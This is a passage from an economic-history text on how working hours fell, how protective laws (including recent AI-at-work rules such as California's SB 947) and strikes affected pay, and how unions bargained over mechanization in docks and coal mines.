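Using data on 274 cities and 118 industries, Whaples (1990), in *Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919*, attributes about half of the wartime fall in working hours to economic growth, which raised real wages by more than 18% between 1914 and 1919 and let workers afford more free time. He attributes about a fifth to reduced immigration, because employers lost workers willing to work very long hours, and about a seventh to stronger unions. Laws had a smaller but noticeable role. If these shares apply to the whole drop of 4.3 hours, growth accounts for about two hours and unions for about 36 minutes.

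His comparison of cities in 1919 suggests that wages mattered less. Where wages were 1% higher, hours were only 0.05% to 0.13% lower. At that rate, an 18% rise in wages would have cut a 55-hour week by between half an hour and 1.3 hours, or at most 30% of the fall in hours. Growth mattered, but the estimate of one half is uncertain.

By 1920, three quarters of states had laws limiting some workers' hours, but these covered only 12% of employees. Whaples found that, after adjusting for other differences, average hours in 1919 were much the same in states with and without such laws. He suggests that legislators may have acted only after the economy had shortened the working week.

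In a survey of economic historians, over 80% accepted that economic growth and higher wages were the main cause of shorter working hours before the Great Depression, and about two thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main cause.

In the Depression employers cut hours to share out the remaining work. The Senate voted 53 to 30 in 1933 for a thirty-hour week, but President Roosevelt backed away from the bill. The Fair Labor Standards Act instead required employers to pay one and a half times the normal rate beyond a weekly limit. That limit settled at forty hours in 1940, when the average factory week was already shorter.

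### Locking in gains and spreading them

Defenders of protective laws can accept most of this evidence and reply that growth made shorter hours affordable, while the law stopped employers from lengthening them again and forced the slowest employers to catch up.

The American evidence for this reply is mixed. Hours barely changed in the 1920s, when unions were weak and no federal law covered most workers, so the shorter hours of the war years lasted without such a law. After 1945, though, the week returned to about forty hours, the threshold for overtime pay, and stayed near it. The cereal company Kellogg's is an example of how shorter hours could erode when they depended on workers' preferences alone. Most of its staff voted in 1946 to return to a six-hour day, but workers gradually chose longer shifts for the extra money, and the last department ended it in 1985.

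The case that laws reached the employers slowest to change is stronger. Some workers' conditions were far worse than the average, and some blast-furnace workers still worked 84 hours a week in 1919. Feigenbaum and Russo find the largest effects among groups of children especially likely to work in factories. Enforcement was decisive in both countries. Limits that were unenforced or could be waived changed little, while the sharpest recorded fall in child labour coincided with Britain's first inspectors.

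As economies grew between 1950 and 1979, annual hours per worker fell by 10.7% in the United States and by 21.8% across twelve Western European countries. Europe had stronger unions and laws that guaranteed longer holidays, but its economies also grew faster, and all of these may have contributed to the larger fall.

### Who pays for safety

Employers may recover the cost of safety laws by lowering pay. From 1911 most American states passed workers' compensation laws, which entitled injured workers to payments without proving in court that the employer was at fault. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found in 1995 that employers passed a significant part of the cost on to some workers as lower wages, and that union members lost less.

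Injured workers and their families still gained, because they had usually received little before and could rarely buy good insurance themselves. But a law can regulate one part of a job and leave employers free to adjust the rest, and the same could happen with rules on AI.

### Laws on AI at work

The clearest recent victory for protective laws on AI came in California. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill restricting automated decisions about workers. HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements". Unions then warned that his record on AI would affect their support if he ran for president. On 30 September 2026 he signed several more bills that unions backed, and Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, counts seven wins out of nine. The two bills he vetoed were meant to protect health workers.

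The best known of the new laws is SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the first of its kind in the country (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). It bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone, and requires a person to check the decision against other information. It takes effect in July 2027 (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026). SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. It does not change the existing 60 days' notice or the penalties (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026).

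| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Limits significant decisions made entirely by software | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, prohibited uses | Bans software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Human oversight of software for hiring, firing and monitoring | Original start date August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 |
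| EU Platform Work Directive | Human decisions on dismissing platform workers | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass their own laws |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Permits more automated decisions, with a right to challenge them | In force since February 2026 |
| New York City hiring law | Yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools | Enforced since 2023 |
| Illinois AI hiring law | Bans discriminatory use of AI in employment and requires notice | In force since January 2026 |
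| California SB 951 | Disclosure of mass layoffs caused by AI | Starts January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Human check before AI-based discipline or dismissal | Starts July 2027 |

Britain has no general law on AI at work. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the think tank IPPR, proposes that employers should have to disclose their use of AI and consult staff before introducing it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of those laws may not survive.

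Most of these laws govern how employers use AI to manage people. They allow employers to replace staff with AI, provided that a human signs the dismissals. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists a few that go further. One stops California State University from replacing faculty with AI, another reserves public school jobs for people, and a third requires businesses to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request. Like the ban on child labour, these rules weaken the employer's alternatives to reaching a deal with its workers. But they apply mainly to schools, hospitals and customer service, where the state already sets many of the terms, and leave most private employers free to automate.

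Enforcement may be as weak as it was in 1833. Employers can satisfy a requirement for human review by asking a manager to approve whatever the software recommends. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) casts doubt on whether companies will admit to replacing workers with AI. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first months.

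### A shorter week paid for by AI

Senator Bernie Sanders's 2024 bill would do more to share the gains. It would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over four years and forbid employers to cut weekly pay. Sanders has since presented a shorter week as a way for workers to benefit from AI, but Congress has not passed the bill. Nolan's imaginary company, which could use AI either to fire half its staff or to cut everyone's hours, would face the mill owners' problem if it alone chose shorter hours. A national law would remove that problem among American firms but not between them and foreign competitors.

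Paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours of work raises the hourly cost of labour by a quarter. If productivity kept growing at its latest rate of 2.4% a year, output per hour would take a little over nine years to rise by that much. Phasing in the shorter week over four years would therefore raise labour's share unless AI sped up productivity growth, prices rose or employers cut jobs.

France offers some evidence on the last possibility. In 1982 its government cut the standard week from 40 to 39 hours and largely protected monthly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found in 2002 that between 2% and 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change. An employer that can hand the work to AI would find it easier to cut jobs than French firms did. If the law instead shortened the week only as fast as productivity grew, employers would have less reason to cut jobs,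 but workers would have to take the whole gain as free time and would get no rise in weekly pay for most of a decade.

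## Strikes and the right to bargain collectively

Protective laws set the minimum an employer can offer. To get more, workers have had to bargain, and their strongest threat has been to stop work together. A large firm loses little if one person leaves over pay, but if everyone stops work at once, it loses whatever it cannot produce without them.

### How a strike works

A strike works by lowering the employer's fallback. In the earlier example, cutting that fallback from $50 a day to $10 raised the wage from $80 to $100. The workers may never need to walk out, because the employer can work this out beforehand.

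An employer's position changes during a strike as stocks run out or new staff learn the work. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, modelled a strike with an early and a late phase. The wage in their model is a weighted average of the wages each phase alone would produce. Each phase's weight is the share of the contract it would cover if the strike never ended, with later money discounted for interest. With a three-year contract, 10% interest and a change of phase after 30 days, the late phase has 97% of the weight, even if the strike ends before then.

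| Situation | Employer's daily earnings, first 30 days | Daily earnings afterwards | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike has little effect | 50 | 50 | 80.00 |
| Strike stops most work throughout | 10 | 10 | 100.00 |
| Employer sells from stock for 30 days | 50 | 10 | 99.40 |
| Employer replaces the strikers after 30 days | 10 | 50 | 80.60 |

Holding a month's stock barely helps the employer, but being able to replace strikers after a month removes almost all the benefit of striking. Machines that could run without the strikers would have the same effect. If strikers' savings ran out after 30 days and their outside option fell from $60 to $40, the wage in the first row would drop to about $70. Unions build up strike funds to prevent this.

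Large stockpiles can weaken a strike. British coal miners won a big pay rise in 1972, when pickets kept fuel from power stations and caused power cuts. Before the strike of 1984, the government built up coal stocks at the power stations. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working, and the strike collapsed after a year without a settlement.

*The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (Cramton and Tracy, 1998) examines 312 large American strikes of the 1980s. Employers hired replacements in 14% of them, and were less likely to do so when the strikers were experienced or labour was scarce. Firms ran at 43% of capacity on average without replacements, 67% with temporary ones and 56% with permanent ones. Strikes lasted 32 days on average without replacements and 217 days with permanent ones. The hiring may not have caused the longer strikes, because employers may have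 turned to permanent replacements in the disputes that were already hardest to settle.

Strikes are puzzling because both sides lose income and would do better to agree at once on the terms they will eventually reach. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020) reviews the explanations. The most common is that a union cannot see how much the firm can afford. Any firm can claim to be short of money, but a profitable one loses more by holding out, so a long stoppage is evidence that the claim is true. Some disputes, such as whether the employer will recognise the union, also allow no compromise, and the side that lasts longer wins. Losing a strike can also destroy a union, which affects every later contract, so both sides may fight hard over a small sum.

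Strikes work only if workers stay out together. Each striker gives up pay for a gain that all will share, so each has a reason to return to work early. Chun and colleagues add union loyalty to their model and find that it makes a strike more likely to succeed, and that a strike can in turn win the union more loyal members.

### Winning the right to strike in Britain

Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, British magistrates could jail workers for up to three months for joining together to raise pay or shorten hours. The 1800 Act also forbade employers to combine, but the penalty was only a fine, which magistrates hardly ever imposed. Many unions survived by presenting themselves as clubs that insured members against sickness.

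Francis Place, a London tailor who had once led a strike, and the member of Parliament Joseph Hume persuaded Parliament to repeal the Acts in 1824. Place expected unions to fade away once they were legal, but a wave of strikes followed. In 1825 Parliament limited lawful combination to bargaining over wages and hours, and made "molesting" or "obstructing" others a crime. Judges interpreted those words broadly. The Tolpuddle labourers' union was lawful, so the prosecution that led to their transportation in 1834 relied on a law against secret oaths.

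Master and Servant law was a greater everyday threat. A worker who left before a contract ended, or walked out without notice, could go to prison, while an employer who broke the same contract could only be sued for money. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in 2013 that there were about 10,000 such prosecutions a year in England and Wales between 1858 and 1875. Prosecutions rose when demand for labour rose, so the law kept workers from leaving for better jobs when they had most to gain by it. After Parliament ended criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose in the counties where prosecutions had been most common.

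The reforms of the 1870s followed a court defeat for unions and an extension of the vote. In 1867 judges ruled that a boilermakers' union could not recover money from its own treasurer, because unions restrained trade and the law would not protect their funds. The same year Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns. The Trade Union Act of 1871 made unions lawful and protected their money, but another law passed the same day kept most picketing illegal. In 1875 Parliament allowed peaceful picketing and stopped strikers from being convicted of criminal conspiracy for doing together what one person could lawfully do alone.

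Employers then turned to civil claims. In 1901 the House of Lords ruled that the Taff Vale railway company in Wales could sue a union for its losses from a strike, and the union paid £23,000 in damages. Parliament reversed the effect of the ruling in 1906, after an election that brought in a large group of Labour members. Union membership grew from about 2 million in 1900 to more than 8 million in 1920, though the First World War also made labour scarce.

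### Injunctions, the Wagner Act and Flint

Courts obstructed American unions more than legislatures did. An employer facing a strike could ask a court for an injunction ordering the strikers to stop, and a judge could jail, without a jury trial, anyone who disobeyed. In 1894 a federal injunction helped break a national rail boycott in support of workers at the Pullman carriage company, and the union's leader, Eugene Debs, went to prison for six months. The legal historian William Forbath estimated that courts issued about 4,300 injunctions against unions between 1880 and 1930.

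The conflict was unusually violent. In *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, the legal scholar White counts roughly 60,000 strikes between 1880 and 1920, in which well over 1,000 people died. Between 1917 and 1921, almost half the states made it a crime to advocate industrial change by sabotage or violence, or to belong to a group that advocated it.

In 1932 Congress restricted federal injunctions in labour disputes. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act) went much further. It forbade employers to punish workers for organising, set up a board to hold elections, and required an employer to bargain with any union that a majority chose. It excluded farm and domestic workers, and so a large share of Black workers. Many employers ignored the Act because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down.

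General Motors was one of the largest of them. On 30 December 1936 workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside a plant that held the dies for stamping car bodies and refused to leave. This stopped the company from bringing in replacements or moving the dies to another factory, as it could have done if the workers had only picketed outside. A judge ordered the strikers out, but the union discovered that he owned more than $200,000 of GM shares. On 1 February the strikers also took over an engine plant. GM's output fell from about 50,000 cars in December to 125 in the first week of February.

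Governor Frank Murphy sent the National Guard to keep order but refused to use it to evict the strikers. On 11 February the company agreed to recognise the United Auto Workers (UAW). Two months later the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act by five votes to four.

The Court also took away much of what had made the Flint strike succeed. In 1938 it allowed employers to permanently replace workers who struck over pay, and in 1939 it allowed them to dismiss workers who occupied a plant. American workers still had a legal right to strike, but they had no legal way to keep replacements out. For about forty years this mattered less than it might have, because few employers used permanent replacements.

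### From wartime orders to the Treaty of Detroit

During the Second World War, unions promised not to strike. In return, the National War Labor Board required firms with defence contracts to enrol new workers in the union unless they opted out within 15 days, and to deduct dues from their pay. The share of households with a union member roughly doubled between 1941 and 1945.

A huge wave of strikes followed the war, and in 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act over President Truman's veto. The Act banned strikes and boycotts aimed at a firm's suppliers and customers, which unions had used to reduce what the firm could earn without a deal. States could now forbid contracts that required every worker to pay union dues, and most Southern states did. The president could ask a court to suspend a strike for 80 days in a national emergency.

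In 1950, GM and the UAW signed a five-year contract that *Fortune* magazine called the Treaty of Detroit. It raised wages by a fixed amount each year for productivity, adjusted them for the cost of living, and added pensions and health insurance. The union gave up strikes over pay for five years and left decisions about investment and production to managers. Many other large employers copied the terms.

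White thinks bargains of this kind doomed the movement. In his account, reformers offered workers higher pay for accepting the employer's control of the workplace, and unions lost the spirit of resistance that had built them. The order of events fits his account, but it is hard to accept this as the main cause because Canadian governments adopted the Wagner model in the 1940s and about 30% of Canadian employees still belong to unions.

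### What unions did to inequality

American incomes became much more equal between the 1930s and the 1950s, when unions grew fastest. Economists long struggled to tell whether unions were responsible, because the government did not ask about union membership in its household survey until 1973. By then, the share of households with a union member had been falling for about twenty years.

Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, filled the gap with old opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, that asked whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. They combined more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, with about 980,000 responses, and added government data for later years. Early pollsters favoured voters and well-off districts, so the economists reweighted the answers to match the census.

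Union households had incomes about 11% to 22% higher (10 to 20 log points) than similar households without a union member. This premium was much the same in the 1930s as in recent years, and it was larger for people with less schooling.

The makeup of union membership has changed far more than the union pay premium. Around 1960, a person was about five percentage points less likely to live in a union household for each extra year of schooling. Unions at their peak therefore raised the pay of people who would otherwise have earned relatively little. Today union members are about as educated as everyone else, so the same premium does less to reduce inequality.

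To test whether unions caused the levelling or merely grew alongside it, Farber and colleagues used two national events that affected some states much more than others. One was the Wagner Act, which they measured by the new union members each state gained per head through official elections and large strikes for recognition between 1935 and 1938. The other was wartime production, which they measured by each state's defence contracts per head from 1940 to 1945, because those contracts came with the War Labor Board's rules.

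In states where either event hit harder, union membership rose more and inequality fell more. These states did not diverge from the others in later periods. Combining the two events, the economists estimate that a ten-percentage-point rise in union density, the percentage of workers who belong to a union, cut the income share of the richest tenth by 6.2 points and raised the labour share by 3.3 points.

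They also estimated how much of the national change in inequality unions explain, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one household has all the income.

| Method | Share of the fall in inequality, 1936–1968 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |
| Comparing union households with similar non-union ones | 23–24% | 10% |
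| National trends | 35% | 21% |

The method that gives the highest figures is the weakest, because many other things changed nationally at the same time. The household comparison leaves out any effect on other workers, such as higher pay at non-union firms trying to keep unions out. A reasonable estimate is that unions caused between a seventh and a third of the levelling.

The state evidence has weaknesses too. It covers only 47 states, and the estimate based on the Wagner Act alone is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Michigan was the most affected state in both periods, and leaving it out makes the effects smaller, though they remain clear. The economists warn against applying results from such an unusual period to other times. If the estimate did apply, the 12-point fall in union density between 1968 and 2014 would have lowered the labour share by about four points.

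Several other studies compare workplaces where a union narrowly won its election with those where it narrowly lost, and find little or no effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that a close vote suggests workers did not expect much from the union, and that most union workplaces did not organise that way. This is a fair point about the 1930s car and steel plants, but it also means that a union in a typical new workplace today might win less than the historical wage premium.

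### Schooling, war and full employment

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz give the best-known rival explanation in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). New technology raises demand for educated workers, and their pay rises faster than other workers' pay unless schools produce them fast enough. In 1910 about 9% of American 18-year-olds had finished high school, and by 1940 about half had. Educated workers became less scarce, so their pay advantage shrank. When the number of college graduates began growing more slowly after about 1980, the gap widened again.

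When Farber and colleagues put schooling and union density into the same calculation, both reduce the pay gap between graduates and others, and the effect of schooling is close to what Goldin and Katz found. But schooling changes slowly, and inequality fell abruptly in the 1940s. Goldin and Katz themselves wrote that this fall "went far beyond what can be accounted for by market forces alone", and suggested that unions played a part.

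The war could have reduced inequality even without unions. Unemployment fell from nearly 15% in 1940 to just over 1% in 1944, so employers had to compete for unskilled workers. The War Labor Board also limited pay rises but allowed larger ones for the low-paid, and steep wartime taxes cut into top incomes. Farber and colleagues therefore compared 1938 with 1947 to leave out the years of wage control, but they could not remove any lasting effects of those years.

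Their best test uses the Korean War of 1950–53. Defence contracts went largely to the same states as before, but this time the government did not require contractors to accept unions. The contracts had no visible effect on union membership or inequality, which counts against the idea that war production alone had reduced inequality. The test is imperfect because the Korean mobilisation was smaller and began when most people already had jobs, so it could not draw in millions of unemployed workers as mobilisation for the Second World War had.

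Full employment and union power also helped each other. Strikers are harder to replace when few people are looking for work, and the wartime government needed output so badly that it made employers accept unions. The evidence suggests that unions played a substantial role, but it comes from a time when the other conditions also favoured workers.

### What union power cost

Higher pay can reduce employment. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that New Deal wage policy prolonged the Great Depression. From 1933 the government let firms in many industries fix prices together if they raised wages and accepted collective bargaining. The Supreme Court ended this scheme in 1935, but the Wagner Act kept pushing wages up. Cole and Ohanian estimated that pay in the affected industries was about 25% above its normal level, and that these policies explain about 60% of the gap between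 output and its long-run trend in the later 1930s.

Gauti Eggertsson replied in 2012 that the same policies probably helped recovery. Prices had been falling and interest rates were already close to zero, so people had reason to put off spending. Policies that pushed up wages and prices led people to expect inflation, which made it cheaper to borrow and spend now. The economy grew by more than 8% a year between 1933 and 1937, although from a very low starting point. The sharp recession that followed came after the wave of strikes that the Flint strike set off, but also after the government cut spending and tightened credit.

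Both arguments rely on models of how the economy would have behaved otherwise, so neither is conclusive. Cole and Ohanian's argument also concerns high wages combined with legal price-fixing. Firms that could raise prices together had less reason to resist pay claims, and their customers paid for the higher wages. The result is weaker evidence about unions in industries where firms compete.

The argument about investment is more relevant to new technology. Suppose a machine would add $50 a day to output and cost $30 a day to pay off, leaving $20 a day to share. Once the employer has bought the machine, a union with a bargaining weight of one half can claim $25 of the extra $50. The remaining $25 would not cover the $30, so an employer who expects this does not buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

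Simeon Alder, David Lagakos and Ohanian argue that constant conflict between unions and managers contributed to the decline of the Rust Belt, the old manufacturing region around the Great Lakes. The region's share of American manufacturing jobs fell from about half in 1950 to about a third in 2000. In their account, the conflict discouraged investment, so productivity grew slowly and work moved elsewhere. Their model attributes about half of the fall to labour conflict. They note that much of the fall happened before 1980, when imports were still small, and that the region's share levelled off once strikes became rare.

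New highways, air conditioning, cheap land and state subsidies also drew factories south. Thomas Holmes found in 1998 that manufacturing's share of jobs was about a third higher just inside states that banned compulsory union dues than just across the border. Those states usually favoured business in other ways too, so he could not separate the effect of the ban. His result still suggests that some of the jobs the Rust Belt lost had moved to other states, which Taft-Hartley had made easier. If the whole country had been organised, unions in one region might have won high wages without losing those jobs.

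In *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?* (2025), Palagashvili and Sharfuddin conclude that American unions have won short-run pay gains but slowed job growth and reduced investment. Farber and colleagues found no sign that higher union membership lowered a state's income per head, and could rule out even a small loss. These findings can both be right if unions reduce employment at their own firms while other employers in the state hire the workers.

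Contracts can reduce the hold-up problem. Under the Treaty of Detroit, GM knew years ahead what it would pay its workers, so it kept the rest of the gain from any new machine. Coal miners and dockers later negotiated agreements specifically about machinery.

### Why membership fell

More than 30% of American workers outside farming belonged to unions in the 1940s and 1950s. The figure was 10.0% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), though it is slightly less reliable than usual because October data are missing due to a government shutdown. British union membership peaked at 13.2 million in 1979. The Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) counts 6.6 million employees in unions in 2025, slightly more than the year before.

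| Union density (%) | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier figure | 20.1 (1983) | 32.4 (1995) |
| All employees, 2025 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| Private sector, 2025 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| Public sector, 2025 | 32.9 | 48.5 |

In Britain, collective agreements cover more workers than belong to unions, and they set pay for about 40% of jobs. In the United States, unions represent only 11.2% of workers.

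Trade and technology explain part of the decline. Imports and automation cut jobs in car, steel and textile plants, where unions were strong, while new jobs appeared in services, where they were weak. Henry Farber and Bruce Western found in 2001 that most of the decline in the American private sector between 1973 and 1998 happened because employment grew more slowly in union workplaces than in others. Technology may also have divided workers. If computers raise the pay skilled workers could get elsewhere, those workers gain less from a union that evens out wages, and may leave it.

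But American construction faces little foreign competition, and union density there also fell, from about 40% in the early 1970s to little more than 10%. Canada faced the same technology and similar imports, yet union density in its private sector is still more than twice the American rate. Farber and colleagues add that models in which technology drives the decline predict a shrinking union wage premium, but the premium has barely changed.

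Differences in law are the most likely reason for the gap with Canada. Several provinces let workers form a union by signing cards, which gives the employer less time to campaign against it, and employers there generally cannot replace strikers permanently. The US labour board held over 7,500 union elections a year in the 1970s, but White reports that it has not held more than 2,000 in any year since 2009. The Biden administration's board was sympathetic to unions but did not reverse the decline.

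Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, place almost all the blame on policy. They point out that wages grew well in the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading quickly but unemployment was low. Pay can therefore rise during rapid technical change, but it may not with every technology, since the internet of the 1990s created a great deal of work for people.

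Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that labour rents, meaning pay above what the same workers could get elsewhere, fell from 12% of the value added by non-financial companies in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s. They based this estimate on the extra wages in union jobs, large firms and high-paying industries. In their view, this loss of worker power can explain the lower labour share and higher profits without any great rise in monopoly. The estimate depends on how much of the extra pay was rent rather than a reward for skills that surveys miss. It also does not show why workers lost power, because cheaper machines or imports could have strengthened employers' bargaining position just as weaker labour law could.

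### Strikes since 1981

In August 1981 American air traffic controllers went on strike, which federal employees have no legal right to do. President Reagan fired 11,345 of them and barred them from working for the government again (The Intercept, 2021). Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had stayed at work kept most flights going. Union leaders believe private employers learned from this that they could replace strikers too.

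The evidence for that is mixed. Cramton and Tracy found that a higher risk of replacement led unions to keep working under an expired contract and pressure the employer from inside, when they might otherwise have struck. But they estimated that returning the risk to its pre-1982 level would have raised the share of contract negotiations that led to a strike by only about 0.8 percentage points. Strikes were also becoming less frequent for other reasons.

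Strikes also stopped raising wages. Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024), in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, used a long-running household survey of American workers and found that strikers gained 5% to 10% in wages before the 1980s and nothing on average afterwards. Rosenfeld, in *Desperate measures*, examined nearly every authorised stoppage from 1984 to 2002 and found no link between strikes and pay, even in industries where unions were still fairly strong. These results may understate what strikers achieved, because many were fighting off cuts. In Cramton and Tracy's data, employers demanded lower wages in 14% of the strikes that were mainly about pay, and keeping wages level in those strikes was a partial success.

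The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) records 30 stoppages involving at least 1,000 workers, down from a peak of 470 in 1952. Three quarters of the 306,800 workers involved in 2025 had state or local government jobs, and only 2% worked in manufacturing.

Teachers have done much better than the average striker. Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg (2024), in *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes*, studied 772 strikes between 2007 and 2023, most of which lasted only a day or two. They compared changes in districts that had a strike with changes in districts that had none. Five years later, strikes had raised teachers' pay and benefits by about 8%, or $10,000 a year. Classes were slightly smaller, and test scores were much the same as they would have been without a strike.

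Many of these teachers' strikes were illegal, so legal rights do not explain their success. Teachers need a degree and a state licence, and a district cannot find thousands of substitutes in a week or move its classrooms abroad. Parents also need childcare when schools close, so they quickly put pressure on politicians. The money for the pay rises came mainly from state revenue, so taxpayers paid for them and no private employer had to give up profits.

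## Accepting machines in return for a share

Teachers could win pay rises because schools cannot run without them. Workers who are equally hard to do without when a new machine arrives can demand something in return for accepting it. They can refuse to work alongside the machine or strike until the employer removes it, and the employer may find it cheaper to pay them than to fight. Unions have asked for higher wages, guaranteed jobs, early pensions or a fund that employers pay into.

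### What consent is worth

With the figures from the earlier example, a machine that increases output from $150 to $200 a day raises the wage from $80 to $105 if the employer needs the worker's agreement to use it. If the employer can install it without that agreement, and it can do much of the job alone, the wage falls to $65. The power to block the machine is therefore worth $40 a day to the worker.

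Signing the deal can destroy that power. Once the machine is running, the employer no longer needs anyone's consent, so the wage may drop to $65 when the contract ends. If the contract lasts six years, the worker gains $25 a day for those years and then loses $15 a day, compared with blocking the machine for good and staying on $80. Ten years at the lower wage cancel the gain, so the deal suits someone who will retire within 16 years but costs a younger worker money.

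That comparison assumes the union could have kept blocking the machine. If the machine was coming anyway, the younger worker should take the deal too, so union members often argue about how long they could hold out. Money the employer pays at the start is also safer than a promise that has to be renewed in the next contract.

### The West Coast dockers

In the 1950s dockers on the American Pacific coast limited the weight of each load and made employers hire a minimum number of men. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes gangs of eight in which four men worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. Shippers were starting to pack goods into containers, which took far fewer men to handle. Harry Bridges, who led the dockers' union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), concluded that it could not resist the change indefinitely and opened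 talks while it could still shut down the ports.

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) allowed employers to change working methods, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". In return, they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund paid for early retirement and topped up a docker's pay if machines cut his hours below an agreed level.

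The agreement protected the employers. The guarantee did not cover hours lost in a trade slump, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, about one day's share of the yearly payment. The fund benefited only men who were already fully registered, so newcomers and the partly registered "B men", who took the work left over after full members had chosen, gave up future jobs and received nothing from it.

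Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million over the contract. The fund's $29 million was about a seventh of that, though dockers also won wage rises. Men over 62 could retire with a bonus of $7,920. More than a third of the members voted against the deal, and younger men were its sharpest critics. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a docker, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that earlier dockers had won.

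The expected loss of work did not come at first, partly because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. In 1966 the fund still held $13 million, and the union voted to pay most of it out as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time men. The next contract raised retirement bonuses but dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, so the dockers gave up their protection against lost work just before containers took over.

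In 1971 West Coast dockworkers went on strike, and the ports closed for 134 days in all. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974), containers had sharply reduced the work, and the dispute centred on who would pack and unpack them. The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours' to partly registered B men. Employers also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but within months a federal judge ruled the tax illegal.

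The dockers who remained did very well. Full-time registered workers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the employers' association's *Contract Highlights*. That average leaves out the people who would have had dock jobs under the old rules but no longer do. Carlsson calls the remaining dockers "a much smaller labor aristocracy", though he accepts that the union may have had no better choice.

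### Coal, 1950

American coal miners had even more power to stop the economy. In early 1950 about 370,000 of them were on strike, and Time reported that the country had two weeks' supply of soft coal left. The March settlement raised pay by 70 cents a day and increased the operators' payment to the miners' welfare fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton. In January 1951 the operators agreed to a further raise of $1.60 a day without a strike.

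Price (2008), in *The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry*, argues that the second rise was payment for union president John L. Lewis's promise to stop opposing machines. The promise does not appear in the published contract, and Lewis did not mention it in his letter to members. David (2024), in *Mechanization Agreement*, dates the understanding to the 1950 contract and says Lewis had already decided to encourage machines in the late 1940s. Coal was losing customers to oil, and Lewis thought the industry would do better with 200,000 well-paid miners than with 500,000 destitute ones.

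He got roughly what he wanted, but much faster than he expected. Daily pay rose from $14.75 in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract*. The number of coal miners fell from 483,239 in 1950 to 189,679 in 1960, according to the federal mine safety agency's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*.

Falling demand for coal explains only part of the job losses. In West Virginia, output fell by about 17% during the decade while mining jobs fell by almost 60%, from about 120,000 to 49,000. If output per miner had stayed the same, the state would have lost about 20,000 jobs. The other 50,000 or so were lost because output per miner roughly doubled.

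Price blames the agreement for much of West Virginia's later decline, which probably gives Lewis's promise too much weight. Machines had been spreading since the 1920s, and without them coal would have cost more and lost even more customers. The stronger criticism is that Lewis made the deal without telling the people whose jobs he was giving up, and that it offered nothing to young people in the coal towns.

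Even the miners who kept their jobs suffered. The new cutting machines filled the air with coal dust, and thousands more men developed black lung, according to e-WV's *Coal Mine Mechanization*. It adds that Black miners were the first to lose their jobs. In 1952 miners were the best-paid large group of industrial workers in the country, but by the early 1970s they earned less than car and steel workers.

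### The miners' fund

For some years the welfare fund was very successful. Its doctors searched the coalfields for injured miners and found paralysed men who had not left their beds for years. By the end of 1955 it had provided rehabilitation for 97,000 disabled miners, according to Southern Exposure, and it soon had ten hospitals of its own.

The operators paid into the fund for each ton of coal, so its income did not fall when machines replaced miners, as it would have if the payments had been based on wages. But the income still fell when coal sales fell, and the rate stayed at 40 cents a ton after 1952 while the number of miners out of work grew. On one day in 1960, the fund cancelled the health cards of 35,000 miners who had been out of work for more than a year. In 1962 it put its hospitals up for sale without consulting the miners.

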